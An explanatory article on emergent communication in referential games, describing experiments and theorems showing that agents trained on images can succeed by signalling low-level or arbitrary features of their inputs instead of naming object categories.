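# Why agents that invent a code for pictures can succeed by signalling low-level image features instead of object categories

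## What is a referential game, and why were its symbols thought to name objects?

A referential game is a cooperative game for two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees a picture, the target, and sends a message. The receiver sees the target alongside one or more other pictures, called distractors, and must use the message to pick out the target. Researchers in emergent communication, a branch of machine learning that studies how artificial agents develop a shared code, have neural networks play this game many thousands of times. The symbols have no preassigned meaning, and training rewards only correct choices. The resulting mapping from pictures to symbols and from symbols to choices is called the networks' protocol.

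Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, trained a pair of networks in this way on photographs and cautiously concluded that the symbols had come to stand for general properties of the objects shown. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that agents of the same design communicated almost as well about random noise. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of messages from such experiments, counts 43 papers that use minor variations of this design, a large number for a small field.

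### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the underlying game in his book *Convention* (1969) to explain how a sign can have a meaning by convention without anyone explicitly agreeing on it. *David Lewis on Convention*, by Lepore and Stone, retells the canonical example of Paul Revere's ride. The sexton of Boston's Old North Church can see how the British troops are coming, and Revere has to place the defences. The sexton hangs one lantern if they are coming by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, provided both men used it. Each gets a pay-off of 1 if their plans match and 0 otherwise.

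Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives the general form of the game, which has *N* states of the world, *N* signals and *N* acts. Nature picks state *i*, which only the sender observes. The sender sends signal *j*, the receiver responds with act *k*, and both earn 1 if *k* = *i* and 0 otherwise. Lewis calls a pair of strategies that earns 1 in every state a signalling system. With three states, the sender might use signal 3 for state 1, signal 2 for state 2 and signal 1 for state 3, while the receiver reverses the mapping. Any reshuffling of the signals earns the same pay-off, so there are six perfect codes for three states and *N*! for *N* states. Players can also get stuck in poor codes. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal and always performs the act that suits the most probable state,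 and neither gains by changing alone.

Lewis assumed rational players who reason about each other's expectations. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* credits Skyrms with replacing rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, and work with neural networks builds on this version. In the simplest case, described in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), the sender keeps a weight for each pair of state and message, and the receiver keeps a weight for each pair of message and act. Rewards change the weights, and a code emerges over many rounds.

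In Lewis's game, the modeller lists the states in advance, so one lantern is clearly about land. Photographs come with no such list. They can be sorted by the animal in them, by brightness, or in countless other ways, and a receiver that only has to pick the right picture may do well with any of several of these. Bouchacourt and Baroni point out that the mathematical results on signalling games concern whether players converge on a code and leave open which features of the input the code relies on.

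### One round between two networks

In the game that Lazaridou and colleagues designed, a round runs as follows.

1. The program draws two pictures and marks one at random as the target. The other is the distractor.
2. The sender receives both pictures, always with the target first, so that the order shows which one to signal.
3. The sender computes a score for each symbol in a fixed vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one symbol.
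4. The receiver gets the symbol and the two pictures in random order. It turns the symbol and each picture into a vector of 50 numbers and takes the dot product of the symbol's vector with each picture's vector (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results). The picture with the larger product gets the higher probability, and the receiver draws its choice accordingly.
5. If the choice is the target, both agents receive 1. Otherwise both receive 0.

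Blind guessing would win half the rounds. To do better, the agents must adjust their weights, the numbers that determine each network's output. Training aims to minimise −E[*R*], the negative of the expected reward, which means winning as often as possible. Ordinary network training passes small corrections backwards through smooth operations, but drawing one discrete symbol out of a hundred is not smooth. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) gives this as the reason the sender typically needs an additional technique such as Reinforce, the rule that Lazaridou and colleagues used. In its plain form, Reinforce makes the symbol and the choice from a won round more likely in similar rounds, and changes nothing after a lost round, because the reward is 0. The two networks share no weights. The training signal contains no information about which symbol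 is correct, because the game doesn't define a correct symbol.

The agents receive each photograph not as pixels but as a vector, a long list of numbers produced by a separate vision network trained beforehand. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) describes how the usual type, a convolutional network, does this. Small filters scan the image for features such as edges and colours and record where they occur. Further layers repeat this on the output of the layers below, detecting increasingly complex and abstract features, and the last layer's output is the vector that describes the picture.

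Agents can base two kinds of code on such a vector. One kind conveys category-level information, which is what different pictures of the same kind of object have in common, such as whatever in the numbers distinguishes beavers from bayonets. The other conveys low-level features, which are properties of the input numbers that do not depend on which object the picture shows. In a photograph, a low-level feature might be the overall brightness or the intensity of certain pixels. In a vector of thousands of entries, it might be that one particular entry is larger for the target than for the distractor. Nouns convey category-level information, and Lazaridou and colleagues tried to find out whether the agents' symbols do too.

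### The experiment with 463 concepts

They took a list of 463 everyday concepts (cat, apple, car and so on) that psychologists had sorted into 20 broad categories such as animal, vehicle and weapon. For each concept they drew 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures, for a total of 46,300. The target and distractor always showed different concepts. The agents received one of two outputs from VGG, a vision network that other researchers had trained to classify ImageNet pictures. One output was the 4,096 numbers of its second-to-last layer, and the other was the 1,000 numbers of its final layer, each of which is the probability of one ImageNet class. Both come from the top of the network, where one expects plenty of category-level information, so if the agents lacked such information, the cause would be their training rather than their input.

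The team compared two designs of sender. The "agnostic" sender is a generic network that compresses the two picture vectors, joins them end to end and computes the symbol scores from the result. The "informed" sender is biased toward comparing the pictures entry by entry, because each of its filters processes the same entry of both compressed vectors together. The team tried each design with vocabularies of 10 and 100 symbols. They trained the agents for 50,000 updates on batches of 32 games and tested them on 10,000 further games.

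To judge what the symbols meant, the researchers used purity, a standard measure of how well a grouping agrees with known classes. They assigned each object to the symbol that the sender used most often when that object was the target. All objects with the same symbol form a cluster. Each cluster then takes the label of its most frequent category, and purity is the share of objects whose own category matches the label of their cluster:

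purity = (1/*N*) Σₖ maxⱼ |ωₖ ∩ cⱼ|

where *N* is the number of objects, ωₖ the *k*-th cluster and cⱼ the *j*-th category. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* works through a case with 17 items in three clusters, whose majority classes have 5, 4 and 3 members; purity is 12/17, or about 0.71. The same page has a warning that matters here. High purity is easy to reach with many clusters, and if every item has a cluster to itself purity is 1 whatever the clusters mean. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also report how far each value exceeds the purity of a random reassignment of the symbols to the objects. The last column below gives that margin in percentage points.

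| Sender | VGG output | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Success (%) | Purity (%) | Margin over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| informed | final layer | 100 | 58 | 100 | 46 | 27 |
| informed | second-to-last | 100 | 38 | 100 | 41 | 23 |
| informed | final layer | 10 | 10 | 100 | 35 | 18 |
| informed | second-to-last | 10 | 10 | 100 | 32 | 17 |
| agnostic | final layer | 100 | 2 | 99 | 21 | 15 |
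| agnostic | second-to-last | 10 | 2 | 99 | 21 | 15 |
| agnostic | final layer | 10 | 2 | 99 | 20 | 15 |
| agnostic | second-to-last | 100 | 2 | 99 | 19 | 15 |

The agents communicate almost perfectly, but their symbols work much less well as names for objects. Even in the best row, more than half of the objects went with a symbol whose majority category was not their own, and these are broad categories like "weapon", not separate words for each of the 463 objects. Still, every value is well above chance (p < 0.001), so the symbols do have some statistical relation to what the pictures show. The informed sender's larger vocabulary was also not just a set of synonyms, since it took around 50 dimensions to summarise which symbols went with which pairs. In a plot of each object's average VGG vector, objects that lay close together tended to share a symbol, though with a good deal of variation.

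That last finding also fits a code whose symbols don't name objects, because VGG already places similar objects near one another. A code that divided the space of vectors along almost any line would therefore tend to put cats with dogs and guns with bayonets, and would score above chance on purity even if the line had nothing to do with animals or weapons.

Oddly, the agnostic sender used only two symbols even when it had a hundred available, yet it still won 99% of its games. Lazaridou and colleagues thought the two symbols noisily separated living from non-living things, but that cannot be the whole code. If the symbols meant only "living" and "non-living", the receiver would have to guess whenever both pictures were living or both were non-living. With pairs drawn at random, that happens in at least about half of the games, so the success rate could hardly exceed 75%.

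*Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), an earlier pilot study, used a similar game and, as a check, restricted the vocabulary to two symbols. The agents still came close to solving the task. The sender's weights showed that it would, for example, send symbol 1 if the third entry of the vector was larger for the target than for the distractor. The study describes this as "in a sense 'cheating'", but grants that no better strategy exists with only two symbols. It warns against codes that are "only effective for the game they are playing".

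The pilot's results were somewhat reassuring about larger vocabularies. If a word like "red" picks out a picture when it is the target, the word should not pick out the other picture when the first becomes the distractor, because the first picture is still red. Comparative codes break this rule constantly. When the agents had two symbols, both symbols broke it in all three of the pilot's datasets, but at most 5% did when the agents had 100. However, the agnostic sender in the later paper also had 100 symbols and ended up using only two.

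### Different pictures for sender and receiver

In the same-image game, the two agents looked at identical pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues then changed this to push the code towards categories. Their argument rests on common knowledge, which is also central to Lewis's account of convention. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* explains that a fact is common knowledge if all agents know it, each knows that all the others know it, and so on without end. Game theorists hold that players can coordinate only on what is common knowledge between them. If sender and receiver look at the same photograph, they can base the code on any incidental detail, even a patch of grey in one corner. Removing these shared details should force the agents to rely on whatever common knowledge remains.

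In the different-image game, the two agents therefore see different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target is a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The informed sender still reached 100% success, and the agnostic sender reached 92% with a vocabulary of 100 symbols and 98% with 10. This success is better evidence than anything in the table above, because a code tied to the details of a single photograph would have failed. It shows that the agents relied on something that pictures of one concept tend to share, but that could be colour or background rather than the concept itself.

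Purity also rose slightly, from 41 to 45% for the informed sender with 100 symbols and vectors from VGG's second-to-last layer. Lazaridou and colleagues took this increase as the expected effect of a game in which only general properties are useful. But the margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21 in the same configuration, because the sender now used 43 symbols instead of 38 and random assignment would also have produced a higher purity. Purity rose in all four configurations that can be compared from the paper, but the margin fell in three of them. For the agnostic sender with the larger vocabulary, it dropped from 15 points to 7. Only the informed sender with 10 symbols improved on both measures, and its margin grew by two points.

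### Teaching the sender some names

In a last set of experiments, the sender alternated at random between the same-image game and an ordinary labelling task, in which it learned to assign 100 human object names to ImageNet pictures. Both tasks used the same internal layer, so that what the sender learned about names could carry over to its messages. Communication remained perfect, and the sender used 88 symbols. Purity rose to 70%, which was 37 points above chance. In 47% of the test pairs whose target belonged to one of the taught classes, the sender produced the right name, compared with 1% by chance.

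The researchers then tested whether people could understand the code. They kept the labelling task but played the game with different pictures, which were regions cut out of real scenes. Most did not clearly contain any of the 100 named objects. The researchers showed people 298 pairs of pictures, each with the word for the sender's symbol, and asked which picture fitted the word better. People chose the target in 68% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the sender produced "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose the right picture. The sample included only pairs on which the artificial receiver had also been right, which may have inflated the figure somewhat.

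These symbols are the most word-like in the paper, and their meaning comes from the labels. They show that a sender taught names can use them in the game, but they are not evidence that the game alone would have produced such symbols.

Lazaridou and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their results "suggest" that the symbols capture general conceptual properties of the objects "rather than low-level visual properties", though they called the evidence from the first game "tentative". Bouchacourt and Baroni, one of whom had worked on the original study, later described that evidence as "inconclusive" and the evidence from the different-image game as "preliminary". They mainly criticised researchers for studying how agents use symbols while giving little or no attention to how the agents represent the pictures. Purity has this limitation because it measures only which symbols go with which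 objects, and a sender that compares entries of a vector can match symbols to objects in much the same way as one that recognises animals.

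## What happened when trained agents were given noise?

Bouchacourt and Baroni studied how agents' representations of pictures change as the agents learn to communicate. In the design of Lazaridou and colleagues, each agent first converts the vector it receives from VGG into a shorter vector, which is its own representation of the picture. Everything the agent does afterwards, including the sender's choice of symbol, depends on this shorter vector. Training shapes the conversion, so an agent may keep, distort or discard any information in VGG's vector about categories such as beaver and bayonet.

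### Two hundred pairs of agents

The researchers kept the 463 concepts, the "informed" sender and the vectors from VGG's second-to-last layer. Their main results come from agents with 100 symbols, but they saw the same patterns with vocabularies from 2 to 1,000 symbols. Results were also very similar with VGG's final layer. For testing, they collected 4,610 new photographs, ten per concept except for two concepts that lacked enough spare pictures.

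Two runs of the same experiment can end differently just because the networks start with different random weights. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore trained 100 pairs of agents on the same-image game and 100 on the different-image game, each from its own random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights). They counted a run as successful if the agents earned at least 80% of the possible reward on a separate set of validation pictures. In the same-image game 96 runs succeeded, compared with only 19 in the different-image game.

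The low number is surprising because Lazaridou and colleagues had reported 100% success for this sender in the different-image game. The best of the hundred new runs won 83% of its test games. Bouchacourt and Baroni write that they reproduced the original set-up faithfully, but do not discuss the gap. Their findings about successful agents in this game apply to a minority of runs.

The researchers expected the sender's and receiver's representations to become more like each other, and more like the input, as training proceeded. VGG already places similar objects near one another, so the easiest solution seemed to be for the agents to keep this arrangement in their own representations and attach symbols to it.

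### The RSA score

Testing this requires comparing vectors whose entries don't correspond. VGG's vectors have 4,096 numbers, the agents' vectors have far fewer, and the tenth entry in the sender's vector need not have anything to do with the tenth entry in the receiver's. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, faced the same problem in neuroscience, where nobody knows which unit of a computer model corresponds to which recording channel in a brain. Their method compares the similarities between items instead of the vectors themselves.

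Bouchacourt and Baroni apply it as follows.

1. Take a collection of pictures and compute, for every pair of them, the cosine similarity of their two vectors in the first network. This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
2. Do the same for the same pairs in the second network.
3. Rank the pairs by similarity in each network and compute the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the two rankings agree.

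The result is the RSA score. It runs from 1, when both networks rank all pairs identically, to −1, when one ranking reverses the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

Suppose the collection has two photographs of dogs and one of a car, which makes three pairs. The similarities below are invented, and each pair's rank is in brackets.

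| Pair | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| first dog, second dog | 0.9 (1) | 0.1 (3) | 0.2 (3) |
| first dog, car | 0.2 (2) | 0.8 (1) | 0.9 (1) |
| second dog, car | 0.1 (3) | 0.3 (2) | 0.4 (2) |

The sender and receiver rank the pairs identically, so every *d* is 0 and their RSA score is 1, even though their similarity values differ for every pair. Between the input and the sender, the ranks differ by 2, 1 and 1, so the squares add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The receiver's score with the input is also −0.5. The two agents agree perfectly on which pictures are alike, but for both of them the first dog resembles the car more than it resembles the other dog.

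In the actual study, the 4,610 test photographs form more than ten million pairs. The RSA score is calculated only from the agents' internal vectors, and *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that the method does not apply directly to messages made of discrete symbols. The score therefore describes the information from which the sender builds its messages, but does not show which part of that information a given symbol conveys.

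### Agreement without fidelity

Half of the prediction came true. The table gives the average scores at the end of training.

| Game and outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same-image, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| same-image, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| different-image, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| different-image, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

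Successful agents in the same-image game end up with almost the same similarity structure as each other, but it is only weakly related to VGG's. Bouchacourt and Baroni tracked the similarity scores over time in their best run. The scores were above zero even before training, which they attribute to the agents' similar architectures and to an untrained network's ability to extract some relevant features from its input. During the first few hundred games, the sender moved closer to the input while the receiver did not. The two agents then converged, and their similarity to the input settled at a low level.

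From this sequence and the failed runs in the same-image game, the researchers infer that the agents seem to have to drift away from the input to communicate. The failed agents in that game did stay closer to VGG's arrangement, but there were only four such pairs. The 81 failed pairs in the different-image game don't support the idea. They ended up slightly further from the input than the successful pairs did, so drifting evidently isn't enough for success. Their agents also agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.74.

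### Had the agents merely stopped telling dogs apart?

A low RSA score between the agents' representations and the input could be harmless. The game never requires the agents to tell one dog from another, so they might gradually lose the ability. Psychologists call a related effect in people categorical perception, in which differences within a category become harder to notice than differences between categories. An agent that treated all dogs as identical would not preserve VGG's ranking of dog pictures, so its RSA score would fall even though it had learned the concepts the designers wanted.

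If this explanation is right, pictures of the same concept should be more alike in the sender's representation than in the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni checked this with z-normalised similarities, which measure how many standard deviations a pair's similarity is from the average. A value of 0 means average similarity, and higher values mean the pictures are more alike. The broad classes in the table are groups like mammals and furniture.

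| Pairs from | Input | Sender, same-image game | Sender, different-image game |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same concept | 1.94 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| the same broad class | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

In the same-image game both values fell, the opposite of what categorical perception would produce. Two beavers were less similar in the trained sender's representations than in VGG's vectors. The different-image game weakened this effect and reversed it for broad classes, which the researchers call encouraging.

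The researchers also looked at the pairs of pictures whose similarity had changed most. Two photographs of avocados, which look reasonably alike to a person, had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in the input, but −0.27 for the sender and −0.59 for the receiver. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 for the sender and 0.95 for the receiver. These are extreme cases, but they illustrate the agreement at 0.98: in both pairs, the sender's and receiver's similarities moved in the same direction, away from the input.

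The averages fit the claim that training in the same-image game removed much of the category-level information in VGG's vectors and rewarded nothing that would have preserved it. A value of 0.57 is still above 0, so pictures of one concept remained somewhat more alike for the sender than pictures picked at random. The sender's RSA score of 0.33 with the input also indicates a weak link. Bouchacourt and Baroni make a stronger claim in their introduction, where they write that the representations "are not capturing conceptual properties at all".

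### The noise test

Bouchacourt and Baroni conjectured that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two inputs rather than relying on concepts. To test this, they took agents already trained on photographs and had them play with random noise as target and distractor. Noise contains no objects, so a sender that works by recognising them would have nothing to report, and the receiver should fall back to guessing, which wins 50% of games. Agents that compare only low-level properties should do almost as well as they did on photographs.

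To make the noise, the researchers drew random vectors from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They divided each vector by its length because they had done the same with the agents' inputs during training. Those inputs were VGG vectors, so the noise apparently went straight to the agents without passing through VGG, replacing the 4,096 numbers that VGG would have produced from a picture.

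A footnote supports this reading. In it, the researchers say that noise with a different variance would have made no difference, since they normalised the vectors. That is correct if the noise goes straight to the agents, because multiplying every entry by ten also multiplies the vector's length by ten, and dividing by the length cancels the change. It may not be correct if the noise first passes through VGG, where stronger noise can produce a vector that points in a different direction.

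Some of the wording supports the other reading. Bouchacourt and Baroni also use the term "pseudo-images" and print a pair of noise vectors as pictures, and *Toward a deeper understanding of the way AI agents see things* (2018), a summary by Facebook, where both worked, refers to "visual noise". The documentation of the released software does not settle the question. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), in *EGG*, present a toolkit for such experiments that includes an implementation of this game, and Bouchacourt and Baroni are among the toolkit's four authors. According to the description of the *EGG* code repository, the implementation builds on Bouchacourt's own code. Neither the paper nor the repository description mentions the noise test.

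If the noise bypassed VGG, only the agents' own layers distinguished the noise vectors, so the result applies to the agents and not to the vision network. Later experiments addressed the separate question of whether agents can also communicate about noise made of pixels.

### What the agents scored

The researchers tested the best pair of agents from each game on all three kinds of input. Each percentage is the average reward over ten test runs, each with 1,000 batches of 32 pairs.

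| Agents trained on | Same-image test (%) | Different-image test (%) | Noise test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| same-image game | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| different-image game | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Agents that had played only with photographs won 95% of their games with noise if they had trained on the same-image game, and 87% if they had trained on the different-image game. The second pair did better on noise than on the game they had trained for (87% against 83%), but that comparison slightly favours the noise test because sender and receiver must have received the same two noise vectors. Separate random vectors would have given them nothing in common to communicate about. The noise test is therefore a version of the same-image game, and the fair comparison is with the first column. By that comparison, the first pair scored 5 points lower with noise than with photographs, and the second pair 11 points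 lower.

Noise vectors are also easy to tell apart in one respect. Two independent random vectors with 4,096 entries are almost exactly at right angles, and their cosine similarity is rarely more than a few hundredths from 0. The cabin and the telephone were about as dissimilar in the input. Noise vectors are meaningless, but they still differ in many ways that a low-level code can use.

In the middle column, however, agents trained on the same-image game won 72% of games with different images, even though they had never needed a code that works across photographs. A code that depended entirely on the details of one photograph would have won about 50%, so their symbols must have tracked something that two pictures of a beaver tend to share in VGG's vectors, whether or not it has anything to do with being a beaver. Training on the different-image game raised this score to 83% and lowered the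 score on noise from 95% to 87%. Lazaridou and colleagues had hoped for changes in these directions when they designed the game, but both changes are modest, and each row describes a single pair of agents.

Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents can communicate about inputs with no conceptual content, which the table shows directly. They add, more cautiously, that the result "suggests" the agents had not extracted any concept-level information during training. This second conclusion does not strictly follow, since a code could carry some category-level information and also work on noise. Facebook dropped the caution and announced that the agents "extracted no concept-level information".

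### Swapping the target

In a last experiment, the researchers examined how the sender chooses its symbol. They drew 1,000 pairs of noise vectors and showed each pair to the sender twice, once with the first vector as the target and once with the second. For both the sender from the same-image game and the one from the different-image game, the most probable symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs.

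Bouchacourt and Baroni interpret this as a sign that the agents compare the two inputs instead of describing the target by itself. Such a code would resemble the one used by the two-symbol agents in the earlier pilot study, and swapping the target and distractor would reverse the comparison. This interpretation is plausible, but a sender that named objects would also change its symbol when the target changed from a dog to a cat.

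The researchers conclude that the agents' representations are tuned to distinguish pictures by "inscrutable low-level relational properties". They compare the outcome to a "conceptual pact", a term from research on human dialogue for partners settling on a shared use of words that suits their purpose. The agents' symbols, however, do not correspond to concepts in the pictures. The word "inscrutable" is fair, because none of these experiments identifies the properties. The researchers infer that the agents use low-level features because the agents succeed even on noise, which contains no concepts. They did not find which entries of the vector a particular symbol depends on.

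### The same result with a newer vision network

Several later studies adopted the noise test as a routine check, but few measured whether agents drift from their input. Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) did so in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, with agents that received their pictures through DINOv2, a more recent vision network. They used 1,200 photographs of everyday scenes, let the sender combine two symbols from a vocabulary of 40, and averaged their results over 15 seeds. During training, the sender's and receiver's representations again became more like each other and less like the input. This drift appeared in all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length they tried. The trained agents also communicated about random noise with above-chance success.

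The drift is less surprising than it was in 2018 because they drew the distractors from the same category as the target. Naming only the category would not have helped the receiver pick out the target, so their agents had a reason to look for something else. The agents of Bouchacourt and Baroni, by contrast, could have won every game by naming concepts.

Bouchacourt and Baroni had proposed keeping the agents' representations closer to the input in future work, hoping this would produce more natural word meanings. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the training objective that grows as any of the three RSA scores (sender with receiver, sender with input, receiver with input) falls below 1. The agents stayed close to the input without losing any success on photographs, but they still communicated about noise at a rate above chance. The researchers tentatively attribute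 this to the penalty also making the two agents' representations of noise more alike, with an RSA score of 0.54 instead of 0.43. Agents can therefore preserve the similarity structure of their input and still have a code that works when the input contains nothing to name, whereas in 2018 success on noise had appeared together with a loss of that structure.

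## Why can agents win without naming the object?

A referential game rewards the agents only for getting the receiver to pick the target. They can do this by naming the object, but any other difference between the pictures also works if both agents use it in the same way.

### One bit is enough

The game that Lazaridou and colleagues designed has two candidate pictures, so the message needs only one bit of information to identify the target. The sender can't signal "left" or "right", because the receiver sees the pictures in random order. But the sender sees both pictures, so it can signal how the target differs from the distractor in some respect that the receiver can check.

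Suppose both agents receive each picture as three numbers instead of 4,096, and score it by subtracting the second number from the first. The sender sends symbol A if the target has the higher score and B if it has the lower one. The receiver scores both candidates, then picks the higher-scoring one if it receives A and the lower-scoring one if it receives B.

| Inputs | First candidate | Score | Second candidate | Score |
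|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs that both agents see | beaver (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.7 | bayonet (0.2, 0.6, 0.5) | −0.4 |
| noise that both agents see | (−0.4, 0.9, 1.1) | −1.3 | (0.6, 0.2, −0.7) | 0.4 |
| other photographs, which only the receiver sees | beaver (0.3, 0.5, 0.6) | −0.2 | bayonet (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.2 |

The sender sends A if the target is the beaver and B if it is the bayonet, and the receiver picks the right picture each time. The rule also works on the noise vectors, because subtraction works whether or not the numbers describe anything. Agents with such a rule would do as well on noise as on photographs, much as the trained agents of Bouchacourt and Baroni nearly did.

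The rule fails in the different-image game. The sender sees the photographs in the first row and sends A for the beaver. The receiver sees the photographs in the third row and picks the bayonet because it has the higher score. This failure depends on the particular photographs. If beavers usually scored higher than bayonets, the rule would usually work across photographs too, and it would carry some category-level information even though no one designed it to.

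Subtracting the second number from the first is only one of many rules that would work. The agents could weight the entries in almost any way and win every round in which the two scores differ, as long as they both used the same weights. Lazaridou and colleagues' agnostic sender won 99% of its games with two symbols, as one would expect from a rule of this kind.

### When arbitrary labels beat names

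A sender that sees only the target can't compare it with the distractors. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that such a sender's message has to work against any distractors that might turn up. Agents can do this with a hashing code, which gives inputs arbitrary but reproducible labels. For instance, the sender could take a weighted sum of the target's numbers, using fixed weights, divide the range of possible totals into 2,048 bands and send the number of the band the target falls in. The receiver would do the same sum for each candidate and look for a match. The label distinguishes the target from most other pictures without describing anything a person would recognise in it.

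The reward can even favour a hashing code over perfect naming. Take a game with 128 candidates, the number in a later experiment with raw pixels, and draw them all at random, so that several may show the same kind of object. Suppose that the sender has *k* equally frequent labels and that the receiver guesses among the candidates whose label matches the message. The expected accuracy is then

(1 − (1 − 1/*k*)¹²⁸) / (128/*k*)

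Suppose each of the 128 candidates takes a turn as the target. If three of them share a label, the receiver picks each one a third of the time, so it wins one of those three turns on average. Each distinct label therefore brings one win on average, and the accuracy is the expected number of distinct labels divided by 128. With 2,048 possible labels, the candidates have about 124 distinct labels on average, which gives an accuracy of 97.0%. A sender that perfectly names 1,000 categories produces about 120 distinct labels and wins 93.9% of the time. For two candidates and *k* possible labels, the same reasoning gives an accuracy of 1 − 1/(2*k*).

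| Equally frequent labels | Accuracy with 2 candidates (%) | Accuracy with 128 candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 97.5 | 15.6 |
| 1,000 | 99.95 | 93.9 |
| 2,048 | 99.98 | 97.0 |

A sender that names every object perfectly still loses some rounds here because the word "beaver" can't distinguish two beavers. The hashing code does better only because it has more labels. A thousand arbitrary labels would score the same as a thousand names, and a sender that also distinguished young beavers from old ones could match the hashing code.

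If the distractors always come from other categories, a sender that names categories perfectly wins every round. The 2,048 arbitrary labels stay at 97.0%, because two pictures of different things can still receive the same label. With only two candidates, the advantage of naming shrinks to about 0.02 percentage points, which is a very weak incentive. The advantage disappears when the sender sees both pictures, as in the original game, because a rule that compares them also wins every round. Both codes then get the same reward, so which one the agents end up with depends on which is easier to learn.

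### Ben Zion and colleagues' theorems

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved general results of this kind. They start from the fact that agents usually have fewer messages than inputs, so that one message has to cover many inputs. If messages mean anything, they argue, the inputs that share a message should resemble each other. They call a protocol semantically consistent if

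E[Var(*X* | *S*(*X*) = *m*)] < Var(*X*)

where *X* is a random input and *S*(*X*) is the message that the sender gives it. The left side measures how much the inputs behind one message vary, averaged over the messages, and the right side measures how much all inputs vary. A protocol that grouped inputs at random would leave the two sides about equal.

The study compares the referential game with a reconstruction game, in which the receiver sees no candidates and must produce the target from the message alone. The agents' loss is the squared distance between the receiver's output and the target.

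In the referential game, the best possible receiver guesses evenly among the candidates that match the message. With two candidates, an optimal sender is one that minimises

Σₘ *P*(*m*)²

where *P*(*m*) is the frequency of message *m*. The content of the messages does not appear in this expression. Its minimum is reached when all messages are equally frequent, so any sender that uses its messages equally often is optimal, however it groups the inputs. The formula for more candidates is longer, but it too contains only the frequencies.

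In the reconstruction game, the best receiver answers each message with the average of all the inputs that share it. An optimal sender then minimises

Σₘ *P*(*m*) Var(*X* | *S*(*X*) = *m*)

which is the left side of the definition of semantic consistency. Every optimal protocol is therefore semantically consistent, provided the sender can produce at least one protocol that is.

One of the proofs uses a small example in which the inputs are the whole numbers from −6 to 6 except 0, all equally likely, and there are six messages. The sender uses one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on up to 6 and −6. Since all six messages are equally frequent, this protocol is optimal in the referential game with two candidates, where the agents win 11 rounds out of 12. But the receiver learns only the number's distance from 0, not its sign. Each pair averages 0, so the inputs that share a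 message vary, on average, as much as all the inputs do, and the protocol is not semantically consistent. A sender that grouped neighbours instead (1 with 2, 3 with 4, −1 with −2 and so on) would win exactly as often. In the reconstruction game, however, the average squared error is about 15.2 for the first protocol and 0.25 for the second.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The main results allow the receiver to be any function at all. A second pair of theorems limits how quickly the receiver's output can change as the message changes, and reaches the same contrast for a stricter property, which also requires similar messages to go with similar inputs.
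- They describe optimal protocols, which training may not find.
- The sender sees only the target, and the distractors are independent random draws. The main results therefore don't directly cover the game of Lazaridou and colleagues, although a sender that sees both pictures has even more freedom.
- Distance between inputs stands in for difference in meaning. A protocol that sorted photographs by brightness could reduce the variance within each message and count as semantically consistent.

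The last assumption limits what we can conclude from the reconstruction result. An optimal reconstruction code groups inputs that are close together, but whether those inputs show the same kind of object depends on how they represent objects.

Ben Zion and colleagues also analyse referential games that use category labels to choose the candidates. If the distractor always comes from a different category than the target, the optimal sender uses each message for only one category, in line with the calculation above. If both candidates come from the same category, the sender does best to give pictures from the same category different messages. If the receiver has to find another member of the target's category instead of the target, the optimal messages carry as much information as possible about the category.

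### How arbitrary were the trained codes?

To test the theory, the researchers trained agents on images of coloured shapes and on handwritten digits. Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, giving 10,000 possible messages, and the receiver had to find the target among 41 candidates. For agents trained on reconstruction, the researchers counted the candidate closest to the receiver's output as its choice. The last column of the table shows the variance that remains when images are assigned to messages at random, keeping the number of images per message the same.

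| Images and training game | Success (%) | Distinct messages | Variance within messages | Variance after random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shapes, reconstruction | 32 | 307 | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| shapes, referential | 62 | 252 | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| digits, reconstruction | 88 | 2,524 | 372 | 1,030 |
| digits, referential | 79 | 402 | 1,226 | 1,785 |
| digits, referential, distractors show other digits | 87 | 287 | 1,382 | 1,822 |

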